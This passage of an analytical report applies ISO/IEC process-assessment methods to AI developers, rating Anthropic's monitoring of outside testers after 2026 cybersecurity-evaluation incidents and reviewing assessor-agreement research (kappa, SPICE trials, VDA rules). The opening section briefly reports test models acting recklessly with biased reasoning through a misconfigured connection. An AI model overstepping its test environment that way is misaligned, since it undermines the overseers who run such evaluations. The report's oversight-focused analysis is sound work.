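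**Monitoring the supplier's safety activities (outcome 8).** Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company acknowledged that its security work had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration before the July search, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

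The August rules do less for Outcome 8 than for the agreement, because they leave most of the checking to the tester, and Outcome 8 requires the developer to find out whether the tester does it. The extension lists communication records and project status reports as the expected outputs, and an assessor would want to see some from before an incident as well as after. Casar asked much the same questions in September about whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who had been responsible for reviewing them. According to his letter, Anthropic had not answered.

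**Reporting, analysing and resolving incidents (outcome 6).** Anthropic responded quickly once it had detected the incidents, but its detection was weak, since it began searching only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It started the search on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. It had still not reached one of them when it published its account on 30 July.

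In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it partly revised this analysis, withdrawing its strong claims about what the models had believed and identifying biased reasoning and recklessness in their behaviour. An assessor might count the correction in the company's favour, as evidence that staff had continued the analysis after the first explanation. To judge whether staff had resolved the incidents, the assessor would need the incident log, the list of corrective actions and proof that someone had tested those actions.

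On the public evidence, a rating of partially achieved (P) would be reasonable for outcome 8 before August, because Anthropic did some monitoring but did not do it reliably. Outcome 7 looks no better for the same period. Both could deserve a higher rating now if records from several later tests showed the new rules in use.

What the assessor counts as an instance could reverse this impression. The three incidents found in July involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. If each run were an instance, supplier monitoring would look almost perfect. If an instance were one partner's work on one model, at least four instances would contain a serious failure, because the incidents involved four models. The second definition is sounder, since a developer supervises a partner's arrangements, not each of the partner's thousands of automated runs. An open connection is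 also a failure of those arrangements even when no model uses it.

A rating for the whole process could hide the problem too. Suppose an assessor rated the two supplier outcomes P and the other six F. The midpoints of those bands are 32.5% and 92.5%, so the eight ratings would average 77.5%, which falls within L. The scale is ordinal, so this average is only a rough guide, but it suggests that safety management could reach level 1 despite weak control over outside testers. The automotive model treats supplier monitoring as a separate process, so the weakness would still show there.

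### Why public documents support no more than level 1

Level 2 requires a rating of F for process performance, meaning no significant weaknesses. Published documents can't support that conclusion, because the developer chooses what to publish and redact, and the assessor cannot pick the instances or question the people who did the work. In early August 2026, for example, a reader relying on Anthropic's own count would have believed there were three incidents when there were four.

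The level 2 attributes depend even more on internal records. The safety extension has a field for additional practices at levels 2 to 5, but ISO/IEC left it blank for both safety management and safety engineering, so assessors have to use the generic practices.

Developers publish some evidence of how they manage safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method that finds ways around its classifiers as well as its outside bug hunters do combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company recorded completion on 6 October 2026. An assessor could use this as evidence that Anthropic sets objectives and tracks them. But it covers a single project and reveals little about who was responsible, whether they had enough staff or how the company handled any delays.

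A rating based on public documents therefore cannot exceed level 1. Even level 1 requires an L, and the public evidence suggests that supplier monitoring before August 2026 fell short of that. Admissions of failure also deserve more weight than claims of success, because a company has little reason to invent them. This makes comparisons between developers unfair. Anthropic's incidents are public largely because it searched its own records and reported what it found. A developer that had never searched would have a cleaner public record and might have worse control over its testers.

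An assessor with inside access could go further, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests such access is feasible. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. On similar terms, a process assessor could read the plans and interview the people who supervise outside testers. The assessor would also need the testers' cooperation, because they may hold the only copy of some evidence, such as the network logs of an environment they run.

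## Do assessors who see the same evidence agree?

Two assessors with full access to an AI developer could read the same contracts and hear the same interviews, yet disagree about whether to rate its supplier monitoring P (partially achieved) or L (largely achieved). Interrater agreement is the extent to which independent assessors give the same ratings to the same evidence. When it is low, a rating depends heavily on who made it. El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, cites awarding contracts as an example of a decision that needs high agreement to be credible.

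Most of the published evidence comes from the SPICE trials of the 1990s, in which assessors tried out drafts of ISO/IEC 15504 on real software organisations. Khaled El Emam, then at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, wrote or co-wrote nearly all the studies of assessor agreement. He also worked on the SPICE project, so the evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the standard, although they published unfavourable results too.

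### How the trials kept assessors apart

In each study the organisers split the assessment team into two or more groups, usually of one person each. All assessors had to meet the minimum requirements for training and experience, but they did not have to be equally skilled, since the people who later used the standard would not be.

The groups attended the same interviews, inspected the same documents and used the same method and tools. If there was too little evidence, they gathered more and everyone looked at it. Each group then rated the same process instances independently. The groups compared their ratings only afterwards, and then agreed on a final set for the organisation. Some assessment methods require the team to discuss its findings at the end of every day. Under those methods, the groups had to hold their daily discussions separately, because joint ones would have spoiled the comparison.

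Sharing the interviews makes agreement easier in one respect, because each assessor hears the answers to questions that only the other thought to ask. El Emam considered separate interviews but noted that they would cost much more and that interviewees might learn from the first round which answers to give in the second. The trials therefore measured how consistently assessors judge evidence but not how consistently they find it, which is a matter of interassessment agreement.

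### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of ratings on which two assessors match. It overstates their reliability, because two people who ignored the evidence would still match some of the time. Kappa, a statistic the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for these chance matches.

Suppose each assessor gives F (fully achieved) to half of the items. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would choose F for 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the items. The same multiplication for L, P and N (not achieved), added to this 25%, gives the agreement to expect by chance. Subtracting it from the observed agreement shows how far the assessors did better than chance. The most they could have exceeded it by is 1 minus chance agreement, and kappa is the ratio of the two:

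kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A negative value means that the assessors matched less often than chance would predict. Two invented pairs of assessors show how the formula behaves:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of F, L, P and N given by each assessor | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0 |
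| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365 | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.335 / 0.635 = 0.53 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The second pair matched far more often but has the lower kappa. Both assessors gave F to nine items in ten, so they would have matched on 82% of items by chance. They beat that by 8 percentage points, out of a possible 18.

A low kappa can therefore mean that the assessors judge poorly or that nearly everything they rated was alike. A reader needs to see how the ratings were distributed to tell which. If both assessors give the same single rating to every item, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened with 4 of the 75 process instances that El Emam collected from the trials. It could easily happen with AI developers too, if assessors examined a few companies with similar practices.

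Park and Jung (2003), in *Evaluating interrater agreement with intraclass correlation coefficient in SPICE-based software process assessment*, tried to get around such problems by using the intraclass correlation, which treats ratings as numbers and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from differences between assessors. They found that it worked in some cases where kappa could not be applied, but not in all of them. This is unsurprising, since a statistic based on variation is also of little use when the ratings hardly vary.

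Another limitation of kappa is that it treats a disagreement between F and L as just as serious as one between F and N. Weighted kappa counts wider disagreements more heavily. One common scheme weights each disagreement by the number of steps between the two ratings. Suppose all the disagreements of the first pair above were between neighbouring ratings. Their average weighted disagreement would be 0.30, against 0.915 expected by chance, so weighted kappa would be 1 − 0.30/0.915, or 0.67. Unweighted kappa for the same ratings was 0.53, so the two kinds of kappa are not directly comparable.

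### Fifteen processes at an aircraft maker

In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, El Emam, Briand and Smith followed this design in 1996 at a UK aircraft manufacturer with 5,000 employees. They studied projects that developed software for test rigs, which engineers used to check an aircraft's electronics before fitting them. The software had to be very reliable because the rigs replaced some flight trials that would have been dangerous or impossible.

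One assessor from the company and one from outside rated each process. Three external and five internal assessors covered 21 instances of 15 processes. The internal assessors had taken a five-day course the week before, and none of them assessed a project they had worked on. The researchers compared individuals because the draft standard did not rule out one-person assessments, and 3 of the 35 assessments in the first phase of the trials had used a single assessor.

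Kappa ranged from −0.13 to 1. The assessors agreed perfectly on four processes, including quality management and system requirements. As a minimum, the researchers required kappa to be significantly above 0.4, which nine processes achieved and six did not:

| Process that fell short | Matching ratings | Kappa | Pattern in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software maintenance | 16% | −0.13 | Internal assessor consistently lower |
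| Quality assurance | 52% | 0.28 | External assessor consistently lower |
| Implementing the software design | 57% | 0.33 | Neither assessor consistently lower |
| Defining the standard process | 50% | 0.37 | External assessor consistently lower |
| Peer review | 74% | 0.50 | Neither assessor consistently lower |
| Software integration and testing | 94% | 0.65 | Nearly all ratings the same |

The last two values are above 0.4, but not by enough to rule out a true value of 0.4 or lower. The ratings for software integration and testing show the effect of skew in real data. The assessors disagreed on only one of 18 practices, yet their kappa was not reliably above 0.4. System integration and testing met that standard with 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.62, because its ratings were more varied.

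Systematic bias explains three of the shortfalls. The internal assessor for maintenance was the company's chief systems designer, who tended to rate the process much lower than his external colleague did. For quality assurance and process definition, the same external assessor gave lower ratings than the internal assessor. The internal assessor for quality assurance defended his higher ratings by saying that he knew things the interviewees had not mentioned. El Emam and colleagues saw this as a bias towards the company. It also means that the two assessors were not using the same evidence, so they may have disagreed less about what they had both heard than the low kappa suggests.

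These three cases make it hard to correct for whether an assessor is an insider or an outsider, because one insider was harsher than the outsider and others were more lenient. A team that combined an AI developer's staff with outside assessors therefore couldn't assume that the staff would be more lenient. The researchers recommended that assessors meet to reconcile their ratings. They thought it reasonable to assume that the reconciled ratings were more reliable, but they did not test this.

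The disagreements over peer review and over implementing the software design went in both directions. The researchers suggested that unclear process definitions, a confusing rating scale or insufficient evidence might explain this, and they advised assessors to examine more evidence for these two processes.

They also looked at where on the scale the assessors disagreed. For five processes, agreement improved substantially when they merged F with L and P with N. Kappa for implementing the software design, for example, rose from 0.33 to 0.68. The assessors of that process mostly agreed on whether a practice belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale but differed over its exact rating. Even this disagreement matters, because a capability level can depend on whether an attribute is rated L or F.

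The minimum of 0.4 is a weak standard. El Emam and colleagues chose it partly because it separated good from bad assessments in the data they already had, and they described it as provisional. Some results were replicated, however. *Interrater agreement in SPICE-based assessments* (1997) reports an earlier study of two of the same processes, software design and quality management. Agreement on both processes met the minimum in each study.

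*Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating* (Fusaro, El Emam and Smith, 1997) analysed ratings by practice instead of by process. Agreement was generally high but was low for one practice. Results by practice can look better than results by process because each practice's figure combines many processes, including those on which assessors agreed easily.

### What counts as a good kappa?

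Researchers at first borrowed their labels for kappa from statistics used in medicine and the social sciences, where 0.41 to 0.60 was "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The originators of those labels conceded that they were arbitrary. El Emam replaced them with a benchmark based on process assessments. He pooled four trial studies, which covered 19 projects in 7 European organisations, and calculated kappa separately for each process instance. Besides the four instances with no usable kappa, he left out one outlier in which an assessor had been extremely biased. The remaining 70 values had a lower quartile of 0.44, a median of 0.62 and an upper quartile of 0.78:

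| Kappa | El Emam's label | Position among the 70 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Poor | Lowest quarter |
| 0.45 to 0.62 | Moderate | Second-lowest quarter |
| 0.63 to 0.78 | Substantial | Second-highest quarter |
| Above 0.78 | Excellent | Highest quarter |

The benchmark ranks an assessment against earlier ones. It does not show that a kappa of 0.80 is high enough to award a contract or license an AI developer. That would require a threshold based on the consequences of wrong decisions, and El Emam found no clear basis for setting one. He left the effect of unreliable ratings on decisions to future research.

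If assessors used the four ratings in the same proportions as the first invented pair, the median kappa of 0.62 would mean that they matched on about 76% of ratings. They would match on about 64% at the lower quartile and about 86% at the upper quartile. An assessment up to level 3 in the automotive model involves five attributes. If disagreements on them were independent, two assessors who matched 76% of the time would produce identical profiles only about a quarter of the time. Identical profiles would probably be more common than that, because real disagreements tend to occur together when one assessor is harsh about several attributes.

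The 70 values come from single assessors. El Emam assumed that teams of two or three would agree better with one another, which would make his benchmark pessimistic for team assessments. He also noted that some processes are harder to rate than others and that, according to earlier research, ratings of more capable processes tend to be more reliable. Ratings of AI safety processes may therefore be less reliable, since many of these processes are only a few years old.

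### The next draft of the standard

The drafters later had assessors rate nine broader attributes instead of the 26 practices. Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, tested the new draft at the French drug company Sanofi, where two of the five authors worked. A single pair of external assessors rated 40 instances of 12 processes, across two parts of the company and five projects, and did not rate above level 3.

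Weighted kappa was 0.78 for process performance, 0.64 for performance management, 0.60 for work product management, 0.64 for process definition and 0.86 for process deployment. It was 0.70 for the capability levels calculated from these ratings, which suggests that converting ratings into levels did not magnify the assessors' disagreements much overall.

These values look higher than the earlier ones, but weighting alone could account for much of the difference. Simon and colleagues said only that their results were consistent with those for the previous draft. Using external assessors also ruled out disagreement between insiders and outsiders. Where the assessors found the model too vague, they added base practices. They added seven for delivering and installing software, including checking the delivery before installation and identifying what training the client needed. Assessors who have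 settled such details together in advance are likely to agree more than strangers who have only the published text.

This time, merging ratings did not improve agreement overall. For work product management, kappa fell from 0.60 to 0 when the researchers merged F with L and P with N, because the merged ratings hardly varied. The researchers cautioned that another pair of assessors or another assessment method might produce different results.

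### What lead assessors found hard

The second phase of the trials, from 1996 to 1998, also included a survey of lead assessors. El-Emam and Jung analysed questionnaires from 57 assessments that had used the draft standard's own assessment model. Forty people led these assessments, some of them more than one. Their median experience was 12 years in software engineering and 3 years in assessment.

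In nearly every assessment, the leader reported that the team had at least a moderate understanding of the four-point scale. But when asked about specific boundaries, leaders in 44% of assessments said the line between L and P had been hard to understand more often than not, compared with 25% for the line between F and L and 21% for the line between P and N. El-Emam and Jung summarise L as "significant achievement" and P as "some achievement", which leaves the assessor considerable discretion.

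In the survey, the leaders also rated how confident they were that they understood each attribute well enough to make consistent, repeatable judgements. For the attributes of levels 1 to 3, 93% to 100% of responses were "very confident" or "fully confident". At levels 4 and 5 this fell to 70% to 74%. The share of "fully confident" responses fell more steeply, from 77% for process performance to 10% to 16% for the four highest attributes. The questions about levels 4 and 5 did not apply in about a third of the assessments, so the figures for those levels are less certain.

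Two confident assessors can still contradict each other. The respondents were also early adopters, who may have wanted the standard to succeed. El-Emam and Jung noted that the standard's weaknesses would in that case be worse than the survey suggests, but added that the participants they had dealt with tended to be quite critical.

The paper advised caution about ratings at the higher levels and recommended a sensitivity analysis, in which assessors change the doubtful ratings and check whether the capability level changes. In the earlier example, the incident handling process was at level 2, with performance management and process deployment rated L and the other three attributes rated F. If a second assessor rated performance management P, the process would fall to level 1, and if they rated it F, the process would rise to level 3. An assessor who reported only "level 2" would hide the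 fact that one debatable judgement could move the result a level either way. If the doubt were about process deployment instead, changing its L to P would leave the process at level 2.

### Internal consistency is a different property

Some evidence for the reliability of process assessment concerns internal consistency, which is easy to mistake for agreement between assessors. It measures how far the separate ratings within an assessment instrument move together, as they should if they all reflect one underlying quality. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith, in *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire*, explain the usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha. To calculate it, a researcher converts ratings into numbers, for example 4 for F down to 1 for N, and adds them up for each process instance:

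alpha = N/(N − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items / variance of the totals)

N is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the items' variances and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the totals vary much more, and alpha approaches 1.

Alpha can be perfect even when two assessors agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose each of them rates three processes on two attributes:

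| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Process A | F, F | P, P |
| Process B | L, L | L, L |
| Process C | P, P | F, F |

Each assessor's two ratings always rise and fall together, so alpha is 1 for both. But the assessors agree on only two of the six ratings, both for process B. Chance would produce the same one-third agreement, so kappa is 0. A purchaser would choose A based on the first assessor's ratings and C based on the second's.

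The published alphas are high. Fusaro and colleagues found 0.91 and 0.96 in two datasets from the first SPICE draft, above the 0.9 that psychologists recommend for important decisions. *The Internal Consistency of the ISO/IEC 15504 Software Process Capability Scale* (El Emam, 1998) used ratings of 332 process instances from 23 organisations, made with the later draft, and reported alphas of 0.89 for the five attributes of levels 1 to 3 and 0.90 for the four attributes of levels 4 and 5. El Emam concluded that cutting the number of ratings from 26 to 9 had not made the scale noticeably less consistent.

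El Emam calculated the two figures separately because the attributes fell into two groups. Those of levels 1 to 3 tended to vary together, as did those of levels 4 and 5, but the two groups were only loosely related. The single six-level scale therefore seems to combine two qualities, which he called process implementation and quantitative process management. Many assessors had already separated them in effect by stopping at level 3.

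Larger studies of the Capability Maturity Model followed. Jung and Goldenson (2002), in *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model*, analysed 676 assessments from 2000 to 2002 and found three dimensions, each with an alpha above 0.9. This is evidence that the model's parts belong together, and they suggested that it should reduce concerns about reliability. But the dataset has only one set of ratings for each organisation, so it can't show whether a second team would have given the same ratings.

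### Agreement on safety processes

No published study appears to measure interrater agreement on the safety extension's processes. The SPICE trials took place more than a decade before ISO/IEC issued the extension and covered ordinary software work such as design, testing, documentation and project management.

Assessors may agree less about an AI developer's safety work. The trial assessors could draw on long experience of design or configuration management, but few people have comparable experience of hazard analysis for general-purpose AI. The L/P boundary would also matter more, because it determines whether a process reaches level 1, and the 2025 version of the extension requires no rating beyond that level. However, lead assessors felt most confident about the process performance attribute, and the Sanofi pair agreed on it fairly well. It is unclear whether either result would hold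 for outcomes as open-ended as identifying a model's hazards.

High agreement between assessors would not show that their ratings are accurate. Jung and Goldenson point out that systematic error makes a measurement less accurate without reducing its reliability. If two assessors both tended to accept any well-documented hazard analysis, they could reach perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) and still overlook the same missing hazard.

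Measuring agreement would take little extra work in an assessment that already had two assessors. They would only have to record their separate ratings before conferring. El Emam proposed using the resulting kappa to judge the quality of an individual assessment. One rating for each of the three safety processes would be far too few, but the assessors could rate all 16 outcomes in the 2025 version for each model release. That is about as many ratings as the aircraft maker's assessors gave each process instance. They would still need several releases, because 18 ratings were too few in the aircraft study to distinguish a kappa of 0.65 from 0.4.

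## Would two separate assessments of one developer agree?

Interassessment agreement is the extent to which separate assessments reach the same ratings. Two teams that visit a developer separately each decide what to read and whom to question, so they could reach different results even if they would rate the same evidence identically. The assessors in the SPICE trials shared their evidence, so El Emam cautioned that the trials tested the reliability of ratings, not of whole assessments.

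El Emam and Goldenson (1998), in *SPICE*, proposed research methods for the trials and explained why agreement between separate assessments is hard to measure. Assessing an organisation twice is expensive, and it was already difficult to find a sponsor for one assessment. The first assessment may also prompt the organisation to improve, so the second team reports a real change that looks like disagreement. If the same assessors return, they may repeat their old ratings to stay consistent, which makes agreement look higher than it is. A single figure from two assessments would not separate these effects.

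### Different samples, different ratings

Two assessments can diverge before the first interview, when the parties agree on the scope. The *Automotive SPICE® Guidelines* (2026), published by the German car industry association VDA, have the sponsor and the lead assessor decide together which processes, sites and product releases to examine. The sponsor is whoever requests and pays for the assessment. One team might agree to examine every past release and another only the latest.

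VDA limits this freedom by recommending a standard set of processes and asking for a written reason for any departure from it. Removing a process once the assessment is under way requires the sponsor's approval. A lack of evidence is not a valid reason to remove one, and VDA recommends a rating of N (not achieved) in that case.

Even if two assessments have the same scope, neither team can examine everything. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), a magazine article about the Capability Maturity Model, reported that assessors usually looked at 10% to 30% of a company's software projects. If a company had 20 projects and two teams each picked 4 at random, there would be a 38% chance that they had no project in common.

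The choice of sample can change the result even when nobody disagrees about any single project. VDA recommends rating each process instance separately and then averaging, with N, P, L and F counting as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The assessor rounds the average to the nearest whole number, and halves go up. Suppose an AI developer's hazard analysis deserves N for model A, P for model B and F for model C, and every assessor would agree on those three ratings:

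| Models examined | Average | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | P |
| A and C | 1.5 | L |
| B and C | 2.0 | L |
| All three, equally weighted | 1.33 | P |
| All three, weighted 30%, 20% and 50% | 1.7 | L |

Level 1 requires at least L, so the process is at level 0 or level 1 depending on the sample. Two teams that each picked two of the models at random would reach different ratings 44% of the time. The last two rows use numbers from VDA's examples and show that weighting matters even when both teams examine everything. VDA lets assessors weight instances by factors such as staff numbers, revenue or the criticality of a part of the product, as long as they explain the weights in the report. For an AI developer, weighting by revenue would give the most weight to the bestselling model, while weighting by criticality might give more to an unreleased model with more dangerous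 capabilities.

Teams also depend on what the company shows them. The company may suggest documents, but VDA leaves the choice to the assessor and recommends picking a few customer requirements and following them through the whole development process. Assessors should also check each document's version history, because a document created shortly before the assessment normally doesn't count.

Interviews are harder to check. One appraiser told Koch about a company whose managers had coached all the developers on what to say. The appraiser stopped the interviews and began naming each interviewee just before the conversation. He thought the company would have earned its rating without coaching. At a weaker company, a team that accepted the coached interviews might have given a higher rating than he would have.

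### Who pays the assessor

Koch also describes two appraisers who acted differently at the same meeting. One, who spoke under a false name, recalled an executive asking, "How much for a Level 2?" She had already concluded that the company was at level 1, so she left. Her colleague stayed, and the company got its rating. This is one person's recollection of events about ten years earlier, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Another appraiser said that some Chinese consultancies had promised their clients a level and then expected him to award it.

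Companies could also use their own employees as lead appraisers. Even when the lead appraiser came from outside, the rest of the team was usually three to seven of the company's own employees. They had to judge their colleagues objectively while their employer wanted a particular level.

The contents list of ISO/IEC 33002, the standard for carrying out assessments, includes a mandatory annex on categories of independence (ISO/IEC, 2015). VDA's procedure covers categories A, B and C but not D, and the assessment report should state the category. Readers can then at least see whether two assessments were equally independent.

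An independent assessor may still work for a sponsor with an interest in the result. In VDA's procedure, the sponsor is responsible for the agreement that selects the lead assessor and, by default, owns the results. An AI developer that sponsored its own assessments could choose the assessor and keep a poor result private. If several developers did this, the published ratings would be too high on average even if every assessor were honest. If a regulator or customer were the sponsor, the developer would not control publication.

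### Standard procedures and trained assessors

According to ISO/IEC, the purpose of ISO/IEC 33002 is to ensure that results are "objective, consistent, repeatable" and representative of the processes. The standard covers how to plan an assessment, collect and validate the data, determine the results and report them. It also divides assessments into three classes with separate requirements. VDA's procedure is for class 3, and the assessment plan has to explain how the team will meet that class's requirements for covering the scope. Two ratings of the same class are therefore easier to compare, but a shared class doesn't show that the teams would have agreed. ISO/IEC (2023) gives further guidance, mainly for lead assessors.

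El Emam and Goldenson had recommended much the same in 1995. They wanted standard procedures, trained assessors with similar qualifications, fixed criteria for sampling projects, and a second round of interviews and documents to confirm the findings of the first. They also noted that measurements generally become more reliable as a scale grows from two points to seven. This favors the optional six-point version of the N/P/L/F scale, which splits P and L into two levels each. However, many lead assessors in the trials already found it hard to distinguish L from P, and the longer scale would add two more distinctions.

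*Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments* (El Emam, Simon and colleagues, 1998) cites a study in which assessors who had only taken a course gave substantially different ratings from those who had carried out at least one assessment. Among assessors with some experience, the number of past assessments made no substantial difference. A supervised first assessment may therefore improve consistency more than a longer course would.

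VDA requires at least two assessors. All of them must be licensed, and the lead assessor must hold a higher grade of licence. The team must also know the technical field, so a team assessing an AI developer would need one of the few people who have experience analysing the hazards of general-purpose models.

Licensing deters assessors from misconduct only if they can lose their licences. When Koch wrote, about 220 people held licences to lead assessments under the Capability Maturity Model. The Software Engineering Institute, which issued the licences, acknowledged one recent case in which it had revoked a licence because the holder had improperly awarded a level. It did not monitor what companies said about their ratings, so it could not know how common cheating was.

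### Rules for doubtful ratings

VDA goes further than general training and gives assessors detailed rating rules to reduce the variation that arises when individuals interpret the same indicator differently. For instance, if staff analyse a proposed change without considering its possible side effects, the assessor cannot rate that practice F. Other rules protect the company. For example, assessors cannot lower the rating for one process's performance because another process's performance was rated P or N, as this would count one failure twice.

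Assessors can depart from a rule if they give a compelling reason in the report. For every weakness, they must explain the evidence and the resulting risk, not just cite the rule. When several rules would lower a rating, the lead assessor decides by how much. The rules cover only levels 1 to 3 because assessors have little experience with levels 4 and 5.

VDA bases the rules on the practice of experienced assessors, so the rules plausibly help, but comparing teams that work with and without them would provide stronger evidence. Similar rules for AI developers might say that a hazard analysis cannot be rated F (fully achieved) if it leaves out the company's internal use of a model. Such a rule would settle one likely dispute in advance, but any mistake in it would affect every assessment.

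Software could take over calculating the averages, flagging ratings that break a rule and recording which document supports which rating. If all teams used the same program, they would also work from the same questions, which matters because El Emam and Goldenson list differences between questionnaires as a source of error. But the assessors would still have to choose the projects and interviewees and decide whether an answer was convincing.

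### What it costs to settle disagreements

Most team assessments include a consolidation stage, in which the assessors compare notes and agree on final ratings. Comparing notes catches some errors, since one assessor may have missed or misunderstood something that another noted. It also takes time, which El Emam and colleagues measured using the 40 process instances from the Sanofi trial.

The time spent on consolidation depended on the type of process. For processes that run across the whole organisation, such as staff training, the assessors spent an average of about 70 person-minutes per instance when their agreement was at the study average of 71%. The fitted line falls from 109 minutes when they agreed on two of the five attributes to 34 minutes when they agreed on all five, or about 25 minutes for each additional match. For processes that belong to a single project, consolidation took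 about 38 minutes however much they disagreed.

The result for organisational processes is based on only ten instances and one pair of assessors who had worked together before. If it holds more widely, disagreement could have serious consequences in an assessment of an AI developer, because incident handling and the safety framework usually apply to the whole company.

The assessors had also spent somewhat more time collecting evidence on the instances where they later disagreed. El Emam and colleagues thought this was because people look for more evidence when they are unsure. The assessors might have disagreed even more without the extra evidence.

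Consolidation gives a team one set of ratings, but it cannot correct an error that all the assessors share. If the company has shown them only its three best projects, they will agree on a rating that is too high. After consolidating their ratings, the Sanofi assessors presented the results to the interviewees, who could contest them and offer more evidence. This gives a company a fair chance to correct mistakes, but the final rating may then depend on how hard its staff argue.

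### How large a difference is meaningful

All these sources of error make a comparison between two firms less certain. El Emam and Goldenson treat an assessment score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average the organisation would receive if assessors could rate it again and again. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between organisations:

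standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Assume, purely for illustration, that capability levels across a group of firms have a standard deviation of 0.8 and that their reliability is 0.75. Neither number comes from real assessments. The standard error is then 0.8 × √0.25, or 0.4 levels. A comparison involves two errors, one for each firm, so the standard error of the difference is 0.4 × √2, or 0.57. To be distinguishable at the usual 95% threshold, the firms must differ by 1.96 times that, which is about 1.1 levels. The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability:

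| Assumed reliability | Standard error of one rating | Difference needed between two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.57 levels | 1.6 levels |
| 0.75 | 0.40 levels | 1.1 levels |
| 0.80 | 0.36 levels | 0.99 levels |
| 0.90 | 0.25 levels | 0.70 levels |

At a reliability of 0.75, a firm at level 3 is not clearly better than one at level 2. Because capability levels are whole numbers, the gap would have to be at least two levels to be convincing. At 0.80, a gap of one level is just enough. El Emam and Goldenson regarded 0.80 as the minimum for good reliability and preferred 0.90.

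The same calculation applies to one firm over time. With a standard error of 0.4, a developer that rose from level 1 to level 2 between two assessments might not have improved at all. Averaging two separate assessments of each firm would reduce the standard error to 0.28 and the necessary difference to about 0.8 levels, but only if their errors were unrelated. Two teams that both relied on documents chosen by the developer would share part of their error.

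This arithmetic is approximate because it assumes that the steps between levels are equal and that the error is the same everywhere on the scale. The kappa values from the trials can't replace the assumed reliability, because kappa is a different statistic and the trials left out the errors that come from collecting evidence.

### Two visits to an AI developer

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and they may resemble each other. If their levels had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the same standard error of 0.4 would give a reliability of 0.36. Most of the variation in their ratings would then be error, even if the assessors were just as careful. A reliability figure from hundreds of ordinary software firms would therefore be a poor guide to the reliability of a ranking of five AI developers.

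A developer that releases a few major models a year does few hazard analyses, so an assessment team could examine all of them rather than a sample.

Confidentiality makes it harder to know whether two teams saw the same evidence. VDA asks assessors to list the evidence they examined for each process and any limits on their access, subject to the company's confidentiality policies. Access can differ greatly even at one developer, as it did between METR's two reviews of Anthropic's claims. A confidential list of file names and interviewees would let a second team check how much of its evidence the first team had also seen, without publishing the contents.

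The time between assessments is a bigger problem. In VDA's experience, results remain reliable for about 12 months for the project assessed, and for less if the company reorganises or changes its processes. AI developers often do both. Anthropic introduced new rules for its outside testers in August 2026, so teams visiting in July and October could rightly rate its supplier monitoring differently.

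Under VDA's guidelines, when a project switches to a new version of its process, the assessor can rate the periods before and after the switch as separate instances. An October team could do the same with Anthropic's supplier monitoring, rating the period up to August separately from the period since. Its rating for the earlier period would be comparable with the July team's, because the process was the same. For this to be a fair test of agreement between assessments, the October team would have to choose its own records and interviewees and not see the July ratings until it had finished.

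## Does a framework written for any domain fit AI development?

ISO/IEC wrote the safety extension for safety-related systems in general, so an assessor would rate an AI developer's safety engineering against the same outcomes as a railway signal maker's. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much of a rating comes from the published model rather than from the assessor's knowledge of the field.

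### What ISO/IEC claimed in 2011

ISO/IEC kept the extension independent of any particular safety standard but expected users to map such standards onto it and add the standards' requirements where necessary. If one of those standards requires a technique or document, the assessor treats it as a choice or requirement of that project, not as part of safety engineering in general.

The framework's independence from any particular domain doesn't support the bolder claim that experienced assessors would need only minimal support from safety experts. A list of outcomes can suit every industry even if only an expert can tell whether a given company has achieved them. The 2025 introduction no longer includes the claim. This doesn't prove that the drafters had changed their minds, but assessors who work without safety experts can't cite the current text to justify doing so.

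### Shared outcomes, different methods

An assessor can ask both a railway company and an AI developer whether staff found hazards, judged their likelihood and severity, and kept a record, even though the two companies' methods are very different. A railway engineer may trace which combinations of component failures could put two trains on the same track, while an AI developer may hire specialists to try to elicit dangerous answers from a model.

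Some failures at AI developers are also ordinary. An experienced assessor from any industry could recognise the weak supplier monitoring behind Anthropic's 2026 test incidents without knowing how a language model works.

Outcomes also tend to last longer than methods, so a list of outcomes that names no techniques should need revision less often. *A Process Assessment Model for AI-enabled Medical Device Software* describes an assessment model based on documents from before December 2024. Regan, Jayaneththi and Mc Caffery already expect to revise the model because new AI standards and regulations keep appearing.

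### What "fully achieved" takes for granted

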